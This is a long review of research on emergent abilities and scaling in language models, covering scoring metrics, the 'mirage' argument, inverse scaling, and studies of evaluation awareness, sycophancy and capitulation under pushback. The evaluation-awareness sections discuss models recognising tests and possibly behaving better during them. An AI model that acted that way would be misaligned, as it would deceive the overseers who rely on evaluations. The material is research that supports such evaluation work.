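Suppose a laboratory retrains its models several times and an ability still appears suddenly at one size. The models may have changed suddenly, or they may have improved steadily in a way the scoring did not show. Researchers have argued about this since 2022, when Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted such an ability.

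One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its architecture was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the changes they had suggested, and the gain came between its 62B and 540B versions.

### Putting a number on suddenness

BIG-bench's developers proposed two measures of how scores change with size. Call the scores y₁ to yₙ, ordered from the smallest model to the largest. Both measures start with the distance between the highest and lowest scores, which counts as negative if the highest score belongs to the smaller model:

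I = sign(position of highest − position of lowest) × (highest − lowest)

They then divide this by a typical step between neighbouring sizes:

linearity = I / √( mean of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)² )

breakthroughness = I / √( median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)² )

One large step between scores raises the mean but hardly affects the median, so a sudden jump gets low linearity and high breakthroughness. Six equally spaced scores get 5 on both measures.

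| Right answers out of 100, smallest to largest model | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow climb: 22, 24, 26, 28, 31, 34 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Lone peak: 27, 22, 34, 26, 21, 28 | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Late jump: 25, 26, 24, 25, 26, 60 | 2.4 | 36 |
| Late jump, more noise: 22, 27, 24, 29, 25, 60 | 2.4 | 7.6 |

The lone peak gets negative values because its lowest score comes after its highest, so a search for breakthroughs would miss it. The last two rows show a more general problem, that the measure depends on the length and scoring of the test as well as on the models. Noise of a few points, which is normal with 100 questions, cuts breakthroughness from 36 to 7.6. If the small models all score exactly zero, the median step is zero and breakthroughness is infinite.

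### The argument that scoring creates the jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered an explanation that needs no sudden change in the models. It starts from the fact that loss falls smoothly with size. If the loss per token follows a power law, the probability of getting one token right also rises smoothly:

p = exp( −(c/N)^α )

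Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants. As N grows, p approaches 1.

The next step is the metric. Exact match gives credit only if every token in the answer is right. If errors are independent, a model gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p^L, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Finally, a test with 50 questions can't show any score between 0 and 2%, so very low success rates usually appear as zero. For a ten-token answer, this gives:

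| Success per token | Average tokens right | Whole answer right | Probability of zero on 50 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.6% | 74% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% | almost none |

The model in the second row gets 2 more tokens right per answer than the first model, and the third gets 1.5 more than the second. Exact match rises by 10 points and then by 49. A laboratory that saw only the 50-question scores would probably conclude that the first model can't do the task at all. Its test has a floor, a range of ability in which the questions are too hard to distinguish weak models from one another. A model that gets 30% of tokens right would also score zero. The laboratory would need about 500 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing the first model succeed even once.

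Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Under exact match, the ability appeared suddenly when the answers had four or five digits. When they counted the edits needed to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance under exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts. Wei and colleagues' list fits this pattern, since GPT-3 acquired three-digit addition and subtraction at 13B and the four- and five-digit versions only at 175B.

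The researchers also created jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

The survey of BIG-bench in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" is weaker evidence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities on a hand-compiled list appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, but this means little unless we know what share of all BIG-bench results use those two metrics. The paper also warns that some jumps may be due to chance, because there are so many combinations of task, metric and model family. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes roughly 90,000 combinations (the paper gives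 a million).

Schaeffer made a stronger claim in public than the paper does. He told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper concludes only that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and accepts that others may be real.

The formula p^L also assumes that errors are independent, which the researchers concede is false. If all of a model's errors fell in the same few answers, a per-token success rate of 0.8 would give 80% under exact match instead of 11%, and the scoring would not distort the result.

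Jumps on multiple-choice tests are harder to attribute to scoring. Wei and colleagues had already considered in 2022 that exact-match scoring might hide gradual progress, but noted that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute these jumps to scoring too, because a question flips from wrong to right once the model rates the right option above every wrong one. This explains a jump on one question, but the average over a whole test jumps only if many questions flip at about the same model size, which the scoring alone doesn't explain.

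### Thresholds that remain under smoother scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested copies saved during training on 12 benchmarks in English and Chinese. At the same loss, models of different sizes scored about the same. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 (in natural-log units, or 3.2 bits per token) and then climbed gradually.

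To check whether the metric was responsible, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, which register partial progress. One was the probability that the model gave to the right option. The other was the Brier score, which for one question is

Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ)²

Here pⱼ is the probability of option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. The threshold remained under both metrics.

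The Brier score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues explain why this isn't evidence of ability. A model that ignores the question averages 1.5 on a balanced four-choice test if it always gives option A a probability of 100%, and 0.75 if it always gives each option 25%. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 can therefore come entirely from the model becoming less confident, and only scores below 0.75 beat guessing. Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to four BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score in the 2023 paper. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing, though this relies on their assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores.

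This is good evidence that a smoother metric doesn't remove every threshold. However, the mathematics benchmarks were scored only by exact match, so the metric argument may still explain those two. What remains on MMLU and C-Eval is also a bend, where a flat line starts to rise, and not a leap. And it occurs at a particular loss, which a smaller model can reach by training on more text. If all models train on the same amount of text, the threshold corresponds to a model size of

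N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

where η is the loss at the threshold, L∞ is the loss that no model size can remove, and N₀ and α come from the fitted loss curve. If α is 0.1 and the gap between η and L∞ shrinks by 10%, the required size nearly triples. A modest change in the data could therefore move the apparent threshold past several neighbouring sizes.

The dispute has continued. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several discontinuities that remain under continuous metrics, including clusters of training runs like those Zhao and colleagues found. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that a steep score curve doesn't establish a sudden change in a model, and looks for sudden changes inside the model instead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

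### When the wrong options move

A year after the mirage paper, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that continuous metrics are not enough to make multiple-choice scores predictable. For individual questions from 12 benchmarks, they measured how closely the score tracked training compute in five model families. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of questions.

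The usual next step is to divide the probability of the right answer by the total probability of all the listed options. After this step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the result to a Brier score changed little, and converting it to accuracy reduced the share further.

The division makes the score depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the right option 40% answers correctly if the other three get 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them gets 60%. The score on a single question can therefore peak at one model size. Suppose the 1B, 2B and 4B models give the right option 26%, 32% and 36%, and the most likely wrong option 30%, 28% and 42%. Only the 2B model gets the question right, even though the probability of the right answer rises with each size.

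This could cause a peak on a whole test only if wrong options gained on many questions at once. That could happen if larger models start to make a tempting mistake that smaller models are too weak to make. Wu and Lo (2024) found signs of this in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. For six tasks known for sudden jumps, they grouped the questions by how well models below the jump had done on them, then plotted the scores of 56 models on each group separately.

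As compute increased, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. In a made-up example, scores go from 34% to 40% and back to 34% on the easy half of a test, and from 18% to 12% and back to 18% on the hard half. The average stays at 26%, so the test seems to show no change. The jump comes when scores on the easy questions start rising again and the two trends stop cancelling out.

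One of the hard questions, from MMLU, is which way heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is from cold to hot without external energy, and small models gave it an average probability of 18%, the lowest of the four options. They gave 29% to the option that would be right without the word "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but misses the negation will do worse on this question than one that guesses at random.

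Wu and Lo also used a continuous metric throughout. It removed the jump on questions in Persian, but scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply. Their 56 models come from many families, so a dip at one level of compute could reflect the training recipes of the models at that level. A laboratory can avoid this problem by repeating the analysis within one family, using answers it already has. Their sorting of questions by difficulty may also pick up habits unrelated to difficulty. On their example of an easy question, the small models' average probabilities fall steadily from 44% for option A to 9% for option D, as they would if the models favoured early letters.

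### Sampling below the floor

Changing the metric also changes what is measured. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, object that smoother scores reveal little about what people want to know, such as how often a model writes a working program. Their method, PassUntil, keeps the original pass-or-fail test but gives the model many more attempts. For each question, the model generates answers until r of them have passed. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They usually set r to 1 or 2, with a limit of around 100,000 attempts.

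PassUntil found success rates of around 0.001% in small models that an ordinary test would score at zero, and these rates rose steadily with size. The metric argument predicts the shape of the curve. If the probability of a whole right answer is P = exp(−kN^(−α)), then

log(−log P) = log k − α log N

which is a straight line when plotted against log N. Hu and colleagues fitted this relationship to models from 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the scores of a 2.4B model. Their best forecast, for a set of programming problems, was 5.987%, and the actual score was 5.990%. The paper's summary highlights this result, but the three other forecasts made with the same method missed by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19% of the actual score. A simpler fit to the same programming results missed by 9%. The method clearly finds a trend below the floor, but the near-perfect forecast was partly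 luck.

The estimate is biased upward when successes are rare. With r = 2, it averages about twice the true rate, because an early success raises it more than a long wait lowers it. The formula (r − 1)/(K − 1) avoids this bias when r is at least 2.

Very low success rates also need to be compared with chance. Guessing a random four-digit number gets a four-digit sum right about once in 9,000 attempts, so a success rate of 0.01% is no evidence of arithmetic. PassUntil doesn't suit four-choice questions because guessing succeeds 25% of the time, which hides small improvements. Van Adrichem and colleagues' hinted scaling laws address the floor differently, by giving models part of the help they need.

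Even with this finer measurement, some abilities grew faster than the formula predicts. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which models had to learn unusual patterns from examples, and on five of them growth accelerated with model size. The need to get several reasoning steps right can't explain this. Each step adds a term to −log P, and the terms for easy steps vanish first, so the hardest steps eventually slow the growth. Hu and colleagues suggest that models contain several mechanisms for a task, and that a better one takes over as the models grow. A curve based on this idea fits well, but each task had only 20 questions, and Hu and colleagues describe their own test of the explanation as superficial.

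### When the answer format is the hard part

A model can also fail a test because it can't express what it knows in the required form. Similarly, children may fail a test because they don't understand the question. Developmental psychologists call such extra difficulties task demands. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether task demands affect weaker models more.

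To test grammar, Hu and Frank showed a model two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and asked it to answer 1 or 2 for the more correct one. They also used a less demanding method, which was to compare the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. For reasoning puzzles, they had the model either write an answer or choose one from a list, which is less demanding. Scores were higher with the less demanding method, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training.

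The grammar comparison is especially useful because guessing gives 50% with either method. On the puzzles, a model that is guessing can still pick the right answer from a short list but will rarely write it. Part of the puzzle gap between the two methods could therefore come from different chance levels. A laboratory that tested grammar only with the more demanding method could easily mistake the size at which models learn to answer such questions for the size at which they learn grammar.

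Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, showed that practice can move an apparent threshold. By training on the test task, they mean practising the kind of question that a benchmark contains, without seeing the benchmark's own questions. They took models trained before November 2023 and fine-tuned them on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks:

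| Practice questions | Training compute at which MMLU scores start to rise above chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs |

The compute threshold fell by a factor of 23, from roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M, although the metric was ordinary accuracy throughout. A linear fit of accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation without practice and 95% with 64,000 practice questions.

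Switching to the Brier score left a sharp rise on MMLU, but accuracy rose more smoothly with compute when the test used a cloze format. In this format, the model doesn't see a list of options, and the tester checks which answer has the highest probability as a continuation of the question. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 led older ones by about 7 points in the usual format but by less than 1 point in the cloze format.

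These results suggest that the change Du and colleagues found at a threshold on MMLU may be real but mostly a change in how well models handle multiple-choice questions. A continuous metric can't detect knowledge that a model is unable to connect to the listed options. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Qwen models also supports this reading, since many of their low-scoring models had failed to give valid multiple-choice answers.

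Fine-tuning is more likely to have revealed the models' ability on MMLU than to have taught it. Practice questions from other benchmarks would supply few of the facts MMLU tests across 57 subjects, and the cloze format gives similar results without any extra training. The lower threshold on GSM8K is weaker evidence of a hidden ability, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which is enough for a model to learn some mathematics.

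### What "has the ability" could mean

The apparent threshold for an ability depends on the metric, the number of attempts and the format. Reporting only graded scores, such as a rise from 0.6% to 11% to 60%, would remove the need for a threshold and prevent many mistakes, but it would leave out what most people want to learn from a test. Hu and Frank distinguish the evaluation, which researchers can observe, from the construct, the underlying capacity they hope to measure. Someone who tests a model on medical questions usually wants to know how it will handle medical problems in other forms, and one score can't establish that, however finely it is graded.

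Some pass/fail cutoffs also matter in practice. A bank transfer with nine of its ten account digits right goes to the wrong account, so exact match is the right metric for that task. The steep rise in exact-match accuracy from 11% to 60% is then a real change in how useful the models are, even if nothing inside them changed suddenly.

Even a very low success rate can matter if someone can check the answers. A model that succeeds 0.6% of the time is useless to a person who relies on its first attempt. But if every attempt has the same chance of success, a person who can check answers automatically and try 500 times will get at least one success about 95% of the time. Safety teams that test for dangerous capabilities should plan for people who can check and retry, because a model that scores zero on 50 questions may still have a success rate high enough to cause harm.

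We can therefore reasonably say that a model "has the ability" if the claim specifies a success rate, a number of attempts and the help allowed, and if the result holds when the question format changes. The 2B model's 34 right answers don't meet this standard yet. If the 1B and 4B models do as well as the 2B on a cloze version of the same questions, the peak probably reflects how the models handle multiple-choice questions, and there is no reason to think that only the 2B model knows the subject.

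## Findings that changed when more sizes and other families were tested

A finding can hold across new questions, new training runs and a different metric, and still apply only to the models that researchers happened to test. The trend may reverse or turn out to be noise when they test more sizes, and it may disappear or reverse in another model family.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it than afterwards. Two studies of how this ability changes with model size used the same 400 prompts and reached opposite conclusions.

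### A power law and its exceptions

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) covered four model families, with sizes from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and reported that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size. It suggested using the law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models from three families and found no common trend.

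Both studies rely on a probe, a simple calculation on a model's activations, which are the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it reads. The researchers fed each model 203 pairs of short prompts, with one side of each pair pointing to a test and the other to real use. They averaged the activations on each side and took the direction from one average to the other:

v = (m_test − m_use) / ‖m_test − m_use‖

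A new prompt's score is the average of h · v over its tokens, where h is the activation at one token. Each layer has its own v and scores. The researchers scored the 400 prompts and calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a random prompt of one kind scores higher than a random prompt of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Manek also simply asked each model whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from deployment. His results for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with intervals and probabilities calculated from his scores, are:

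| Qwen 2.5 model | Right answers out of 400 | 95% Wilson interval | Probability under guessing | Best probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 224 | 51% to 61% | 0.009 | 0.711 |
| 1.5B | 197 | 44% to 54% | 0.64 | 0.791 |
| 3B | 190 | 43% to 52% | 0.85 | 0.792 |
| 7B | 236 | 54% to 64% | 0.0002 | 0.690 |
| 14B | 246 | 57% to 66% | 0.000003 | 0.754 |
| 32B | 235 | 54% to 63% | 0.0003 | 0.730 |

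The smallest model, at 0.5B, seems to have an ability that the next two lack, but the result is borderline because it depends on how we correct for multiple tests. Its 224 right answers are clearly above chance when taken alone (p = 0.009). Manek tested 11 models, however, which lowers the Bonferroni limit to 0.0045, so the result fails. It also fails narrowly under Holm's method. It passes under the Benjamini-Hochberg method, and under Holm's method applied only to the six Qwen models. The 0.5B model needs testing on new prompts before anyone tries to explain its score. The three largest models pass under every method.

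Exactly half of the 400 prompts come from tests, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 200 right. The balance of the answer key therefore does not explain any of these results.

Between neighbouring sizes, only the rise from 3B to 7B, with 46 more right answers, remains significant after correcting for the five comparisons (p = 0.001). If we treat the models' answers as independent, the drop from 0.5B to 1.5B has a p-value of about 0.06 and the drop from 14B to 32B about 0.4. In a logistic regression across all six sizes, the odds of a right answer rise by about 6% with each doubling in size (95% interval 2% to 10%). The line fits badly because the scores look more like a single step between 3B and 7B. Still, Qwen's larger models are better at this task than its smaller ones, and the apparent U-shape at the bottom of the range may be noise.

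Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend. Its 2B, 9B and 27B models got 308, 244 and 203 right, and both drops are well beyond sampling error. This is the study's strongest evidence that the effect of size depends on the family. The two Llama 3.2 models scored at chance, though the 1B model gave a readable answer to only 60% of the prompts. Manek used only one wording of the question and one trained model per size, so quirks of wording or training could explain part of the Gemma decline.

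### What the probes can and can't show

With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC in this range is between 0.02 and 0.03, so two models need to differ by about 0.07 before the difference is likely to be real. In Qwen 2.5, the drop from 0.792 at 3B to 0.690 at 7B exceeds that threshold and remains significant after correction for testing five steps in size. The rise to 0.754 at 14B is too small to meet the threshold, so the data support a fall after 3B but not a dip specific to 7B. Gemma 2 falls from 0.756 to 0.586 over its range, far more than sampling error would explain.

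From 3B to 7B, the probe got worse at separating the prompts while Qwen itself got better at it in its answers. Across the six Qwen models, the correlation between the two measures is −0.73, but six models are too few to establish a negative relation (p = 0.10).

Chaudhary and colleagues plot their AUROCs without confidence intervals, so readers can't tell which deviations from their curve are meaningful. Because they used the same 400 prompts, differences smaller than about 0.07 could be noise in their results too.

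Both studies report only each model's best layer, and choosing the best of many layers inflates the score. If a model had 30 layers that carried no information and varied independently, the score furthest from 0.5 would on average be about 0.07 away, at 0.57 or 0.43. The true inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble one another. Larger models have more layers to choose from, but going from 32 layers to 80, as Llama 3.1 does between 8B and 70B, would add only about 0.01. Reporting the best layer therefore makes weak models look better than they are, but is unlikely to have created the power law. Choosing the layer with half of the prompts and measuring it with the other half would remove the inflation.

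Scoring probes by their distance from 0.5 causes a different problem. Chaudhary and colleagues treat an AUROC of 0.35 as equal to one of 0.65, because either shows that the probe separates the two kinds of prompt. But at 0.35, the direction that meant "test" in the training pairs points towards real use in the new prompts, so two models can get the same score with probes that work in opposite ways. Manek took the highest AUROC instead, so a layer at 0.2 could rank best under Chaudhary and colleagues' measure but not under his. He also cautions against interpreting the sign at all, because the method builds the direction from answer tokens and then applies it to whole prompts. The distance also can't exceed 0.5, so it must stop following a power law at some model size.

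The exclusion of Qwen matters more, because removing a family partly for not fitting a trend makes the trend look more general than it is. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis, citing its anomalous pattern and earlier reports that its training data had included benchmark questions. They disclosed this, and their appendix shows that Qwen's scores lack the rise with size that they had expected. The abstract in *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, a forum post about the work, lists Qwen as one of two families the project would examine. Chaudhary and colleagues also kept Gemma-3-27B, whose best layer was the third, although they had treated a similar peak at layer 2 in Qwen2.5-32B as a possible sign of the same anomaly.

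Manek tested the contamination explanation by giving each model the first 60% of a test question and measuring how closely its continuation matched the rest. The overlap was low for every model, between 0.11 and 0.16, and no higher for Qwen than for the others. Every model also found these prompts harder to predict than similar ones from the same dataset, the opposite of what memorisation would cause. These checks used only 50 and 100 questions, and they can't rule out that a model had read a lot about AI evaluation in general. But they make it hard to justify excluding Qwen for having memorised this benchmark.

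The small number of sizes per family is another weakness. The 2025 paper counts 15 models but names only ten outside Qwen: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS model. Of these families, only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to show the shape of a curve.

Qwen 2.5 is the only family the studies share, and it doesn't follow the law in any of them. Manek's results therefore don't refute a rising trend in Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1, but they show that one curve can't describe open models in general, and there is little basis for forecasting evaluation awareness in an untested family.

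Part of the disagreement comes from treating evaluation awareness as a single quantity, when it can grow with size on one measure but not on another in the same models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across 37 open models and found that most did not correlate with each other. Models' ability to identify tests when asked was mostly sensitivity to benchmark format. However, models that were better at identifying tests tended to be less swayed by the framing of harmful requests, and this strong correlation barely changed after controlling for size (ρ = −0.79 before, −0.77 after). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which studied six open models, also argues against using a single metric.

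### Sycophancy in base models

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with whatever view the user expresses. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that it rises steeply with model size. They found the same rise in models before reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training stage that many people suspected of causing sycophancy. This was surprising because a base model has only learned to predict text, and there is no obvious reason for it to predict that an assistant will agree with the user.

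A rerun of one of their tests on OpenAI's models in 2023 gave a very different result. The model sees a short biography in which a researcher states an opinion, then chooses whether to agree or disagree with a claim. Siding with the user 50% of the time means no tendency either way. The base model davinci, the largest original GPT-3, sided with the user 53.7% of the time (95% interval 51.2% to 56.4%), and the newer base model davinci-002 did so 53.5% of the time (51.3% to 55.8%). GPT-4's base model reached 56.7% on 1,000 questions (roughly 54% to 60%). Two later models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions were clearly sycophantic.

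These intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large effect, so low statistical power doesn't explain its absence. There may be a slight preference for agreement, but there is no sign of the steep rise with size. Changing the last few words of the prompt moved davinci from 53.7% to 56.7%, which is as much as the gap between davinci and GPT-4.

One proposed explanation was that the two groups had scored the answers differently. Perez and colleagues counted how often the agreeing answer was the more likely one, while the rerun averaged its probability. Scoring OpenAI's models both ways gave very similar results. Another proposed explanation was that Anthropic's "base" models, unlike OpenAI's, had already learned to imitate a helpful assistant. Perez replied that the models in the paper had no such training. The pretraining text may still have differed in how often people in it agree with one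 another, but neither test can establish that. The trend in Anthropic's family did not transfer to OpenAI's base models.

### When the largest models recover

On some tasks, accuracy falls as models grow, a pattern called inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for such tasks in 2022, received more than 80 entries and awarded 11. The prize covered five model families, and the largest model was Gopher, with 280 billion parameters.

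*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim et al., 2022) tested the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest used about five times as much training compute as any model tested in the Inverse Scaling Prize. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, accuracy fell and then rose again as the models grew, and on the last, Repetitive Algebra, it rose throughout.

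The six U-shaped tasks and Repetitive Algebra changed category for different reasons. On the six tasks, PaLM's performance also declined with size but then improved at a larger size, so extrapolating the decline would have given the wrong prediction. On Repetitive Algebra, PaLM's performance never declined, so the earlier finding of a decline did not transfer to this family.

The proposed explanation is that each task contains a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. One of the prize tasks, Redefine, tells the model to treat a sum as text and asks for the first digit of "998+109". The right answer is 9, but a model that does the addition gets 1107 and answers 1. If a model does the true task with probability t, and otherwise falls for the distractor with probability d or guesses between two options, then

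accuracy = t + (1 − t)(1 − d)/2

A small model that can do neither task scores 50%. A medium one with t = 0.05 and d = 0.5 scores 29%, and a large one with t = 0.6 and d = 0.9 scores 62%. The ability to do the true task grows throughout, but accuracy falls before it rises. This account would fit Wu and Lo's question about heat flow, where models that know some physics miss the word "doesn't". Wei and colleagues call the explanation speculative and did not test it. Accuracy could also dip because fewer training runs succeed at some sizes, as Zhao and colleagues found on their counting task.

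Even after the upturn, the 540B model was no better than the 1B model on several tasks, and on one, about negated questions, even the best model scored near chance. The left side of the U-shaped curve also depends partly on the 1B model, which the researchers trained separately on 40 billion tokens. The 540B model was trained on about 780 billion, judging from its compute. With only four sizes tested, one model with an unusual training run could change the curve's shape.

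The prompt also affected how performance changed with model size. Adding one worked example turned all four remaining declines into U-shaped or flat trends. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, performance on three of those four tasks improved steadily with size. However, the reasoning prompt required models to write out an answer, while the original test compared the probabilities of fixed options. On Redefine, the upward trend appeared mainly because the small models did worse in the new format. Whether a task shows inverse scaling therefore depends on the prompt and the scoring method.

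*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) reported that resistance to prompt injection, where text in the input tries to override the user's instructions, first improved with model size and then got worse. McKenzie and colleagues expected performance on this kind of task to keep getting worse as models grew. They also discuss OpenAI's report that performance on Hindsight Neglect, another task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, had recovered with GPT-4, but they doubt whether GPT-4 belongs in the same series as its predecessors. If it doesn't, the recovery could come from a change in training rather than from size.

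### One sentence or five

A prompt can also make model families appear to differ when they don't. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and objected to their correct answers. Some objections were simple ("Are you certain about that?") and others were emotional, expressing disappointment. They counted how often a model then switched to a wrong answer.

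Their earlier study had used one fixed sentence for each kind of objection. In Llama-3.2-1B, emotional objections had seemed much more effective than simple ones, with an odds ratio of 4.0. The new study used five wordings of each kind and compared the two kinds on the same questions:

| Model | Only the emotional objection worked | Only the simple one worked | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15 | 37 | 0.41 |
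| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 49 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30 | 35 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45 | 19 | 2.37 |

The large effect in Llama-3.2-1B disappeared. The new estimate is 0.86, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.4, so the new data contradict the old estimate. The other three effects are significant after correction for the four planned comparisons between types of objection. The families therefore do differ at the larger sizes, where simple doubt works better on Qwen and emotional appeals work better on Llama.

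The formula for a score's uncertainty should include another term, U/M, where U is the variance between wordings and M is the number of wordings the test uses. If the test uses only one wording, M is 1, and adding questions does not reduce this term. The new test changed the wording and also had nearly twice as many questions, so either change could explain the different result. Testing Llama-3.2-1B on every question with the original wording would separate the two explanations.

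Models withdrew their answer without giving another in only 0.9% of cases with the original sentences, but in 25% to 30% with three of the paraphrases, often because those paraphrases left out the request to reconsider. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it has no friends. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, counting such replies as giving in would move the odds ratio from 0.41 to 1.47 and reverse the conclusion. Running a model at lower numerical precision, which increases rounding error, also changed the verdict on about one answer in ten.

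The study also found that the rate at which models gave up correct answers peaked in the middle of the size range. The rates for the five Qwen models, from 0.5B to 14B, were 18%, 31%, 24%, 18% and 15%. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 0.5B to 1.5B, which is about two standard errors even if a model always responds the same way to every objection on a given question. But the researchers challenged each model only on questions it had answered correctly, and the smallest model probably got mainly the easy ones right. Testing every model on the questions that all of them answer correctly would show how much of the peak remains.

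At 0.5B, objections turned right answers wrong at five times the rate they turned wrong answers right. This ratio fell with every increase in size, to 0.7 at 14B. In Llama, it fell from 3.6 at 1B to 1.0 at 8B. The researchers had predicted in writing that objections would do more harm than good at every size, but this was not true of the larger models. The agreement between the families is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta made the 1B and 3B Llama models by cutting down the 8B model and training them to imitate larger ones. The Llama models are therefore not independent tests of size, and neither is the Llama pair in Manek's study.

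Aamir and Bin Adil also built probes for giving in. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.632, higher than with shuffled labels, but removing its direction from the model's activations had no detectable effect on behaviour. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the AUROC was 0.778, removing the direction cut the rate of giving in by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3). In Llama-3.1-8B, where the AUROC was 0.710, removing it again had no detectable effect. Most AUROCs for the evaluation-awareness probes in Manek's study fall in this range, so they are weak evidence that the models use the information the probes detect.

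Probes may partly be detecting the wording of the prompt. In three of Aamir and Bin Adil's models, many attention heads in the first layer could separate the outcomes, although heads that early have done too little processing to reflect a decision to give in. Manek found that the best probes for Qwen2.5-14B and 32B were in the first few layers, and suggests that large models represent the context more abstractly, but surface differences between the two sets of prompts could produce the same result.

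### A trend that needs the same prompts and a real family

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured whether models give the same output when asked the same thing twice. Each model listed the rules and conditions in a prompt. The score was the number of items found in both runs divided by the number found in either, averaged over pairs of runs.

| Pair of models | Shared prompts | Larger or later model's difference | p-value |
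|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B and 120B | 18 | −0.380 | 0.005 |
| Ministral 3 8B and Mistral Large 3 675B | 18 | +0.061 | 0.37 |
| MiniMax M2.1 and M2.7 | 2 | 0 | none |

The 120B gpt-oss model was much less consistent than the 20B model, and the difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for three comparisons. Combining Sarkar's repeated measurements in another defensible way lowers the 20B model's average from 0.76 to 0.68, which is still far above the 120B model's 0.39. The Mistral result is compatible with no effect of size or a modest effect in either direction.

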